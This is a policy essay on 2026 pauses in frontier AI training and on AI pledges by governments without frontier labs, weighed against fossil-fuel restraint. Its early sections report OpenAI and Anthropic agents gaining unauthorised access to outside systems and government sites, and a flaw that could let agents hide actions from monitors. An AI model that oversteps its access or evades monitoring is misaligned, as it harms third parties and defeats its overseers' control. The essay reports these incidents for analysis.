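Anthropic reported similar trouble on 30 July, when it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its testing and training. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

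| What stopped | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed, though some smaller runs were still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | At most 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, but OpenAI abandoned the run that had caused the incident |
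| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: hacking tests of unreleased models by outside evaluators | No end date by 31 August | Anthropic's own tests resumed after a brief pause |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date of the large run's return, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the October date. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* give the details for Anthropic.

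All of these measures were narrow. ChatGPT and the service that gives other businesses access to OpenAI's models kept running during the September pause. Around the time of the August pause, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* announced that the company had joined a project to build about eight gigawatts of AI infrastructure in Ohio. A company can sincerely want a safer training process and still plan to train much larger models. Similarly, Petro's government stopped signing exploration contracts but aimed for a million barrels of oil a day.

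### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It said that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on new features. Gizmodo reported that this reassignment began in early April, so the July disclosures cannot have caused it.

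A pause is likely to cost a lab more in delayed sales than in idle machines. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a lab spends $40 million a day on computing for research and a 14-day pause leaves a quarter of its machines idle. The lab wastes $140 million. If the pause also delays by 30 days a model that would have added $20 million a day to its profits, the lab loses another $600 million. A lab can often find other uses for idle machines, as OpenAI did with smaller training runs and safety tests, but delayed sales are harder to make up.

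GPT-6.1 was due in October, and GPT-6.2 arrived 17 to 47 days after that, depending on the intended date. Bloomberg's economists pointed out that a delay costs more when rivals already sell models of similar quality, because customers can switch. But the pauses do not seem to have worried investors much. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had pushed back its stock market listing to 2027, but Mint did not connect this with the pauses.

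Delay is much more costly in AI than in oil. The oil that Petro's government left undiscovered is still there for his successor to sell, so Colombia mainly lost four years of interest on the proceeds. A frontier model loses much of its value within months because better ones replace it, so a lab that waited four years to release one would have almost nothing left to sell.

When one American lab pauses, its domestic rivals gain the most because they are closest behind. The company therefore bears most of the loss, and the United States very little. If all American labs paused while Chinese labs kept going, a two-week pause would use up about 7% of a seven-month American lead, and a year-long pause would more than erase it. President Trump's worry about losing the lead is therefore a reasonable objection to a long national slowdown that China does not match, but a weak objection to pauses like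 those of 2026.

A national slowdown would also reduce investment in the United States. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, calculated that spending on computing equipment and software accounted for about 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates how much growth depended on this spending, because much of the equipment was imported and some of the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Still, the United States has much more at stake than Denmark or New Zealand had when they stopped offering exploration licences. It would lose growth and possibly military strength, whereas Colombia risked losing royalties and taxes.

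### A company's pause and a government's halt

A government that stops awarding licences restrains every company that wants one, even those that object, whereas OpenAI could restrain only itself. Its shareholders and customers bore the cost of the pause, and the executives who decided on it were still in charge when it ended. Petro left most of the cost of his policy to later governments, so OpenAI's decision was more convincing in this respect.

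But OpenAI would probably have given up much of the same anyway, because its August and September pauses were mostly for repairs. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg. Continuing without repairs would have risked lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI held back a model more capable than the one it was selling while a competitor was ready to take its customers. But a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product for businesses that want to trust it with work, so OpenAI's caution partly served its commercial interest.

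All these pauses were easy to reverse, and the companies meant them to be temporary. OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. It tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out, and it fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified this.

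Outsiders would find it hard to check a pause. Anyone can see whether Colombia has held an auction, but AI training takes place inside private data centres, and the public learned of Anthropic's pauses only because Anthropic disclosed them. Unless inspectors have access, a rival deciding whether to slow down has to take the company's word that it has paused.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

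Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that the world might become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards. Oil producers similarly argue that other countries will replace any barrel they leave in the ground. The argument has some force in both cases, and perhaps more in AI, where a company that paused would also lose its influence over how the technology develops. But every lab can make this argument, and if they all act on it, none will pause.

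The old promise had never bound Anthropic very tightly. The company could always revise its policy, and the text warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Many people still took it as a firm promise to stop. Like Petro's halt, it lasted only as long as the people in charge wanted it to, though at Anthropic the same management made the promise and withdrew it.

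About five months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents and then paused some of its training. The policy change therefore did not end the company's restraint, but it removed a reason to expect restraint in the cases that matter most, when a pause would be long and a competitor would overtake Anthropic.

Anthropic now says the world would benefit from "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry. Like Timor-Leste with its gas, Anthropic would accept a shared limit but will not stop alone. Its sincerity is as hard to judge as Timor-Leste's, but it could make its offer easier to test by publishing how long it would pause, and what inspection it would accept, if named competitors did the same.

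OpenAI has asked for changes to SB 53, California's law on the safety of frontier models, that would require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so the change would cost it less than it would cost a rival that has none. That is no reason to doubt the proposal, because companies are more likely to accept a cost when their competitors must pay it too. A law can impose the cost on all of them, whereas regulators might treat an agreement among rivals as a cartel.

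### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

The American government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally enforceable and does not require anyone to slow down.

In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI was almost entirely good but needed care, and that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation to stifle it, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported.

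Xi Jinping, by contrast, called on the United States and China that same day to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In 2025, China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But its government wants AI in use across most of the economy by 2030, and Xi has not offered to slow Chinese development.

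The country in second place loses little by asking for caution. If the United States slowed down and China did not, China would catch up, so Xi has a reason to recommend restraint whether or not he would practise it. If both slowed down, though, China might remain in second place, which it presumably does not want. A Chinese offer to open its own data centres to inspectors would be much better evidence of its intentions than a speech.

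In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

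After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden was narrower, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement probably requires the two countries to give up little, because "involved" can mean almost anything and American military policy already required human judgment over the use of force. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that neither leader announced a major breakthrough.

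On 16 November the United States announced its strictest measure of that month, which would require exporters to get licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies could not use them in data centres there. American-based companies are exempt. China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule costs the United States some chip sales but does not limit American labs. It may also make a joint slowdown harder, because China can reasonably suspect that an American proposal for restraint is another way to keep it behind.

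### What prompted the labs to act

The incidents explain most of what the labs did. Both companies cited them, the pauses began soon afterwards, and the work they paused was mostly the kind that had gone wrong. The delay to Astra is a partial exception, because Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI was also worried about what the model could do.

Rivals seem to have affected the companies' disclosures more than the companies' actions. In mid-August Anthropic still insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced its pause days later, and before the end of the month Anthropic revealed that it had paused some work too. OpenAI's example may have made Anthropic's pause easier to admit. No Chinese lab seems to have announced a similar pause, and the American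 government did not change its position.

There is little sign that the law forced either company to act. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about Astra's delay. Neither company said that its staff had demanded a pause, though companies rarely admit to such demands.

Foreign governments' only visible role was testing advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed unusual data transfers while testing OpenAI's models on 28 July. OpenAI said the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection and worked with the company on the investigation. A week later the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test. These findings gave both companies more evidence, from a government neither controls, that their safeguards were too weak.

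But Britain was supplying information, not threatening anyone or asking for a halt. Its institute could find the problems because it had skilled staff and access to the models. OpenAI had also begun restricting its research systems before the institute noticed the data transfers, and Anthropic's pauses followed the three incidents it had disclosed itself.

OpenAI's agents had also intruded on an Australian government portal and several American government sites, which gave Australia good reason to complain. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the September pause to such activity, but OpenAI's report attributed the pause to the gap in its internet filter. Neither company has said that a foreign government's demand, or a pledge by countries without frontier labs, influenced its decision to pause.

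## AI pledges by states without frontier labs

Governments without a frontier lab have signed a series of declarations on AI since 2023, and most have voted for talks on autonomous weapons. A government can use such a text to ask others to stop, to promise not to build something itself, or to accept a duty that requires it to give something up now. Endorsers of the fossil fuel treaty do at least the first, but governments have rarely asked AI developers to stop.

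### Summit declarations

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in November 2023. Twenty-eight governments and the European Union agreed to identify the risks of frontier AI together and to keep studying them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*. The United States and China both signed the agreement.

Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris : 61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA* reported that at the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, called for AI that is open, inclusive and ethical, and for a market that a few companies do not dominate. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later gave a count of 64, which included bodies such as the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain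 refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, whereas a British spokesperson complained that the statement offered too little of practical use on global governance.

The United States did sign the next declaration, in Delhi in February 2026, along with 85 other countries. The declaration promoted voluntary measures and contained no concrete commitment to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, had said the day before its release, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and evidently saw no conflict between that position and the text.

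### Military AI

Support for declarations on military AI has shrunk. More than 50 countries endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Singapore institute RSIS (2026) counted 40 signatories later that month. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since reached 45 and includes neither the United States nor China.

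The A Coruña text sets out 20 non-binding principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. They apply to the signatories' own armed forces, some of which, including Ukraine's and Britain's, are developing or using such weapons, so some signatories are making rules for technology they have or are building. But the principles don't rule out any weapon, and signatories need to share information about their oversight only where national security allows.

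In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to adopt its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. It adopted a second a year later by 166 to 3, and in November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a third by 156 to 5. Russia and the United States voted against the third, though the United States had supported the first two. The resolutions call for reports and talks but are not binding.

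In Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference works by consensus, and governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A binding agreement would also have restricted the seven countries' own armies, so their proposal comes closer than any of the declarations to a promise not to build, though they would give something up only if others did too.

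### The calls of autumn 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 prompted a new round of statements. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and verify compliance.

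Twenty-two leaders signed, from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. Many news reports mistakenly gave the number as 22 countries. The United States, China, Britain and France were all missing at the launch. By November the total had risen to 32 states and the Commission, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

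The testing would be mandatory for companies, and some reports described the call as a demand for binding measures, but the signatories did not promise to require the testing by law. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* noted that they also did not ask anyone to stop or slow research. Stubb said he would prefer an institution within the UN, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved.

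France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for AI Security on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed at the launch, along with companies and civil society groups, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but did not sign that day. Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

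The Paris Call commits its signatories to more than the Nordic one does. Developers pledge to publish the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders test them, build in ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and pledge to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm across borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). These commitments give justice ministries real work but require governments to give up fairly little.

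On 23 November the UN and Barbados held an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. There, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to start discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

No government seems to have asked for a pause in frontier development or a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). The demands to stop have come from private individuals and organisations. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Its supporters included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, but apparently no government. A month later, scientists and public figures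 signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

There is already one binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. It requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. It excludes national defence and sets no limit on how capable a model may become.

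| Text | Governments in support | Notable absences | Asks others to stop | Promises not to build | Costs signatories something now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 at publication | United States, Britain | No | No | No |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Apparently none | All | Yes, for certain uses and behaviours | Not applicable | Not applicable |
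| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | 156 | United States and Russia voted against | No | No | No |
| A Coruña text on military AI, February 2026 | 45 | United States, China | No | No | Very little |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 | Few; the United States signed | No | No | No |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September 2026 | 20 at launch, 32 by November | United States, China, Britain and France at launch | No | No | No |
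| Paris Call for AI Security, November 2026 | 6 at launch, 18 two weeks later | United States, Britain and Japan at launch | No | No | A little |

### Why the signatures may be cheap talk

Most signatories have no frontier lab to restrain, and the governments that have one can ignore them. The day after Stubb and Støre published their call, Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. No lab is known to have changed its plans because of the call.

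Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, called the Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature showed that the industry approved of it. The timing of Kratsios's remark supports her view, since the American government signed as readily as governments that want global rules, even though it rejects such rules.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined what would make such statements credible. It applied the four mechanisms of costly signalling to AI and judged signals by whether the sender would lose something by failing to follow through. One of its examples was Anthropic, which had held back its first Claude chatbot until a rival released a similar product, and so gave up early sales and attention.

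The Finnish-Norwegian call does poorly by that standard. A leader can lose face by breaking a promise, but Stubb's signature commits Finland to very little that it could fail to do. Companies would be responsible if they refused to test their models, and Finland could truthfully say it had asked for a UN institution even if the UN never created one.

Governments have also signed pledges while competing for AI investment, which suggests that they don't expect signing to deter investors. For example, the Delhi summit that produced the declaration also attracted over $250 billion in commitments for AI infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026).

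France has repeatedly promoted both AI pledges and AI development. It co-hosted the Paris summit of February 2025, and that same week Macron promoted plans for €109 billion of AI investment in France, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Much of the money was to come from foreign investors, who had no reason to fear a statement in favour of open and ethical AI. In September 2026 Macron told the UN General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models. He also said that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Seven weeks later he launched the Paris Call.

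This record isn't hypocritical, because the Paris Call is about testing, and a government can want both a large car industry and compulsory crash tests. But it means that France's support for AI safety is almost no evidence of whether France would give up building a frontier model if it could build one. Macron's speech is better evidence of that.

France could sacrifice more for its position by requiring Mistral, its leading AI developer, to meet the Paris Call's standards before foreign rivals do. Monitoring as heavy as OpenAI's would be harder for Mistral to sustain, because it has far less computing power to spare, and would slow a company that Macron badly wants to succeed. Macron has instead proposed making market access conditional on agreement to the principles, which would put the same pressure on foreign companies.

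### Why they may still matter

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, judged the Delhi declaration more favourably than Kak did. He called its commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to develop them into binding ones. His view depends on governments finding it easier to strengthen an existing text than to start from nothing. But successive declarations can also lose supporters, as the three on military AI did.

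Even pledges that require almost nothing of their signatories can indicate what governments want, particularly when some refuse to sign. The United States backed the first two military declarations and the first two General Assembly resolutions, then opposed or stayed out of the next declaration and the next resolution. Signing the A Coruña principles would have required almost nothing of it, so its refusal is fairly good evidence that its policy had changed. Britain's refusal in Paris is harder to interpret, because it said it wanted a more practical text.

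The demands that governments leave out can also be informative. The leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian call asked for testing and chose not to ask for a pause, though they could have done so just as easily and were writing two months after AI agents had broken into a company. Some probably think a pause would be a mistake, and others may have feared American anger or wanted a text that more countries would sign. Either way, American officials could learn from the call that Germany, Canada and Singapore were not demanding a halt.

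Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's opening debates in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Far more governments are paying attention, but they don't necessarily agree on what to do. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, for example, spoke mainly about the danger that poorer people and countries would miss out on AI's benefits.

Declarations can also help people inside the host states. A senator who wants compulsory testing can point out that America's allies want it too, and a campaigner can quote a foreign leader to show that the idea is respectable. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre used the September speeches and signatures in this way. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that operates in the United States and Europe. He welcomed the leaders' appeals but argued that they fell short, and he asked for much more, including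 licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves.

There is little sign so far that this has influenced a host state's decisions. The most plausible example is the channel for serious AI incidents that the United States and China announced on 25 September, four days after the Nordic leaders had asked governments to share incident reports. But the two countries were already discussing the channel before Trump and Xi met. The Nordic request may have made it slightly easier to announce, though nobody has shown that it did.

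The best argument for the declarations may be that they prepare governments for a crisis. In 1984 and 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. By September governments had used the guidelines to write two binding conventions, and the one on reporting came into force the following month. The negotiations would probably have taken longer without the guidelines.

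A serious AI accident could make the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call for shared reporting useful in the same way, since governments would already have discussed the idea. But states with reactors, including the Soviet Union, belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency and wanted the conventions after Chernobyl. The United States and China would have to want an AI agreement too. The call is also much less detailed than the nuclear guidelines were. It mentions "capability thresholds" that would bring states together but does not define them, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate them.

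Non-binding agreements have already produced some institutions. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that all 193 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, and that a year later the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular forum for governments. The panel warned in September 2026 that existing safeguards were "unravelling". It can inform governments, but it cannot inspect a lab without the lab's consent.

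Britain's AI Security Institute has had more practical effect. The British government announced it a week before the Bletchley summit and has since spent tens of millions of pounds a year on it. In July 2026 the institute's staff noticed the unusual data transfers from OpenAI's models. The Bletchley declaration helped draw attention to this work, but the institute's budget paid for the expertise. By the standard in *Decoding Intentions*, paying for skilled evaluators every year is an installment cost, which a government can bear without having a frontier lab in its country.

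Few governments could do the same. Gill, citing the World Bank's latest development report, said that rich countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and the poorest have six. A signature is often all a poor country can contribute at once, so the fact that signing takes little effort does not show that the government is insincere.

### Giving up the chance to build

The comparison with fossil fuels fails in an important respect because a country without a frontier lab may be able to fund one, while Tuvalu cannot create coal deposits in its territory. A lab needs chips, electricity and skilled people, which a country can buy or attract if it has enough money and other countries agree to sell. Some governments without a lab could therefore give up a great deal by making a binding promise not to build frontier AI.

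The United Arab Emirates has shown how quickly a state can enter the field. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest models that anyone could download. Training it took about seven million hours of AI chip time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to about $14 million, not counting staff, data and failed attempts. The best models now cost far more to train, and Falcon no longer competes with them.

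The Emirates have not given up trying to build frontier models. Their foreign minister signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September 2026. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that two months later, at the summit, another minister promoted the Falcon models, including a new one for the Emirati dialect. The call permits this work. A promise not to build frontier models would also permit a small dialect model, but it would rule out any frontier model the Emirates might later try to build.

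Even a country with no plans to build a frontier lab could lose by promising never to build one. Suppose a lab would cost $20 billion and have a 5% chance of success, and success would be worth $300 billion. The expected return is $15 billion, which is less than the cost, so the government does not build. But suppose there is also a one-in-four chance that the cost will soon fall to $5 billion while the other figures stay the same. Building would then have an expected net gain of $10 billion. The option to wait is therefore worth a quarter of that, or $2.5 billion, and a binding promise would give it up.

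The result depends on how much success is worth. If building became cheaper for everyone, rivals would build too, and success might be worth only $100 billion. The expected gain would then be $5 billion, equal to the cost, and the option would be worth nothing. A government might still want its own lab so that its army or civil service did not have to depend on a foreign one.

| | Cost of building | Expected gain | Value of building | Value today of keeping the option |
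|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions now | $20 billion | $15 billion | None | – |
| Costs fall, prize unchanged (25% chance) | $5 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Costs fall, prize shrinks (25% chance) | $5 billion | $5 billion | None | None |

AI pledges differ from oil pledges only in degree. A small state with promising but unexplored waters also gives up a real chance by renouncing exploration, as Guyana would have if it had done so before its oil discoveries. Many signatories of AI declarations could not raise even $5 billion. Moldova, for example, would give up as little by promising not to build a frontier lab as Tuvalu would by renouncing coal.

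A pledge not to build a frontier AI lab would be most informative if it came from a state that could plausibly afford to try. Norway has plentiful hydroelectric power and a sovereign wealth fund worth roughly $2 trillion. If it bound itself not to build or finance a frontier lab while an international agreement was being negotiated, American and Chinese officials would have some reason to believe that it was giving something up while asking them for restraint. They might still reply that Norway had never shown much interest in building a lab, and the selection effect would remain because the governments that most wanted one would refuse to sign.

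The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer precedent for an AI pledge by a state without frontier labs than the fossil fuel treaty is. Sweden had spent about twenty years studying how to build a bomb before it signed in 1968, so it gave up something it could probably have made. In return, the treaty promised members without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, though those powers have honoured that commitment poorly.

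In return for a promise not to build frontier models, governments without frontier labs would probably want something similar, such as guaranteed access to the best models at a fair price. The Nordic leaders have already said that stronger oversight should not make access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries. Neither the United States nor China has offered such a deal, so Macron's advice that every region should have its own models is understandable.

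Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as building frontier AI. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, owns shares in OpenAI, and the Emirates are building a data centre campus planned to reach five gigawatts, part of it for OpenAI's use. If the pledge covered only domestic labs, the Emirates could sign it and still help to finance and power frontier AI development elsewhere.

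## What states without frontier labs could withhold

Frontier labs get much of what they need from abroad, including most of their chips and the machines that make them. A state that controls one of these supplies could threaten to withhold it, as the United States once threatened to withhold fishing rights from Japan over whaling. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the state, so it would be much better evidence of the state's intentions than a signature on a declaration. The harm to a lab would depend mostly on whether it could find another supplier.

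### What labs need from other countries

| What labs need | Main suppliers outside the host states | How much labs depend on them | Who controls the supply | What withholding would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | Netherlands | ASML makes all of the most advanced machines | The Dutch government, though the United States also claims a say | Sales of a leading national company, American retaliation |
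| Advanced processors | Taiwan | TSMC makes almost all leading AI processors | TSMC and the Taiwanese government | Most of TSMC's revenue, perhaps American military support |
| Fast memory | South Korea | About 80% of supply in 2025 | SK Hynix, Samsung and the Korean government | Part of an industry that earns a quarter of exports |
| Data-centre sites and power | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and others | About 10% of capacity is outside the United States and China | Local governments, but the United States licenses many of the chips | Investment and access to chips |
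| Investment | Gulf states, Japan | Minority stakes | Sovereign wealth funds and private investors | Future profits, influence with the labs |
| Customers | European Union, India and others | Many users, but the labs publish little about revenue by country | Regulators | Access to the best models |

Making an AI chip requires machines, processors and memory, so a long stoppage in the supply of any of these would hold up most new chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, says the supply chain is so narrow that outsiders would struggle to copy it.

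Even a complete stop in chip supplies would take time to hurt the labs, because they would keep the chips they already had. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power would otherwise double every seven months, which is roughly its recent pace. After a year without new chips, the labs would have about 30% of the computing power they had planned for. They could still train new models, but smaller ones than they wanted.

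Taiwan has already tried to use chip exports to apply diplomatic pressure. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, and suspended them two days later. Limits on exports to American companies are far less likely, because those companies provide most of TSMC's revenue and Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, so Taiwan's leverage will probably shrink.

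South Korea is in a similar position. Two of its companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. But the third large supplier, Micron, is American and would be willing to take their customers. South Korea also depends on American troops to help defend it against North Korea.

A lab can more easily replace sites, money and customers, since many countries can offer them. Chatham House observes that the United Arab Emirates used its energy and capital to negotiate access to American AI but still depends on American technology.

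The American chip export rule of November 2026 makes that dependence clearer, because it also requires a licence for any data centre anywhere that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to *KI-Chip-Exportregeln* (2026). A local government can refuse land or electricity to an American lab, but the lab can build elsewhere. The country would then lose the investment and might not get chips for other users.

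Investors have less power than the size of their stakes suggests. At least three members of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, have pledged money through their sovereign wealth funds, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar own shares in frontier labs, and Japan's SoftBank owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. If these investors refused to buy new shares, the labs would raise money on somewhat worse terms. Selling their existing shares would do even less, as with divestment from nuclear weapon makers.

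Anthropic said in 2025 that almost 80% of consumer use of its Claude chatbot came from outside the United States. But customers abroad also need the labs, and a country that threatens to stop buying could lose access first. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes how in June the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading model, because of worries about cybersecurity at home. America's allies lost access as well, and he thinks the government barely considered the effect on them.

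### The Dutch controls on ASML

ASML makes machines that use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and no other company makes them. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, some of which can still make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch government has restricted sales of both to China in five main steps.

| When it took effect | What the Dutch government did | The American part |
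|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Let a licence to export an EUV machine to China lapse | The first Trump administration had lobbied against the sale |
| September 2023 | Required licences for the more advanced DUV machines | The two countries and Japan had reached an understanding in January |
| January 2024 | Partly revoked licences it had already granted | American officials had reportedly asked ASML to cancel some deliveries |
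| September 2024 | Required licences for two older DUV models | The United States had already restricted them |
| April 2025 | Required licences for more measuring and inspection equipment | The United States had similar controls |

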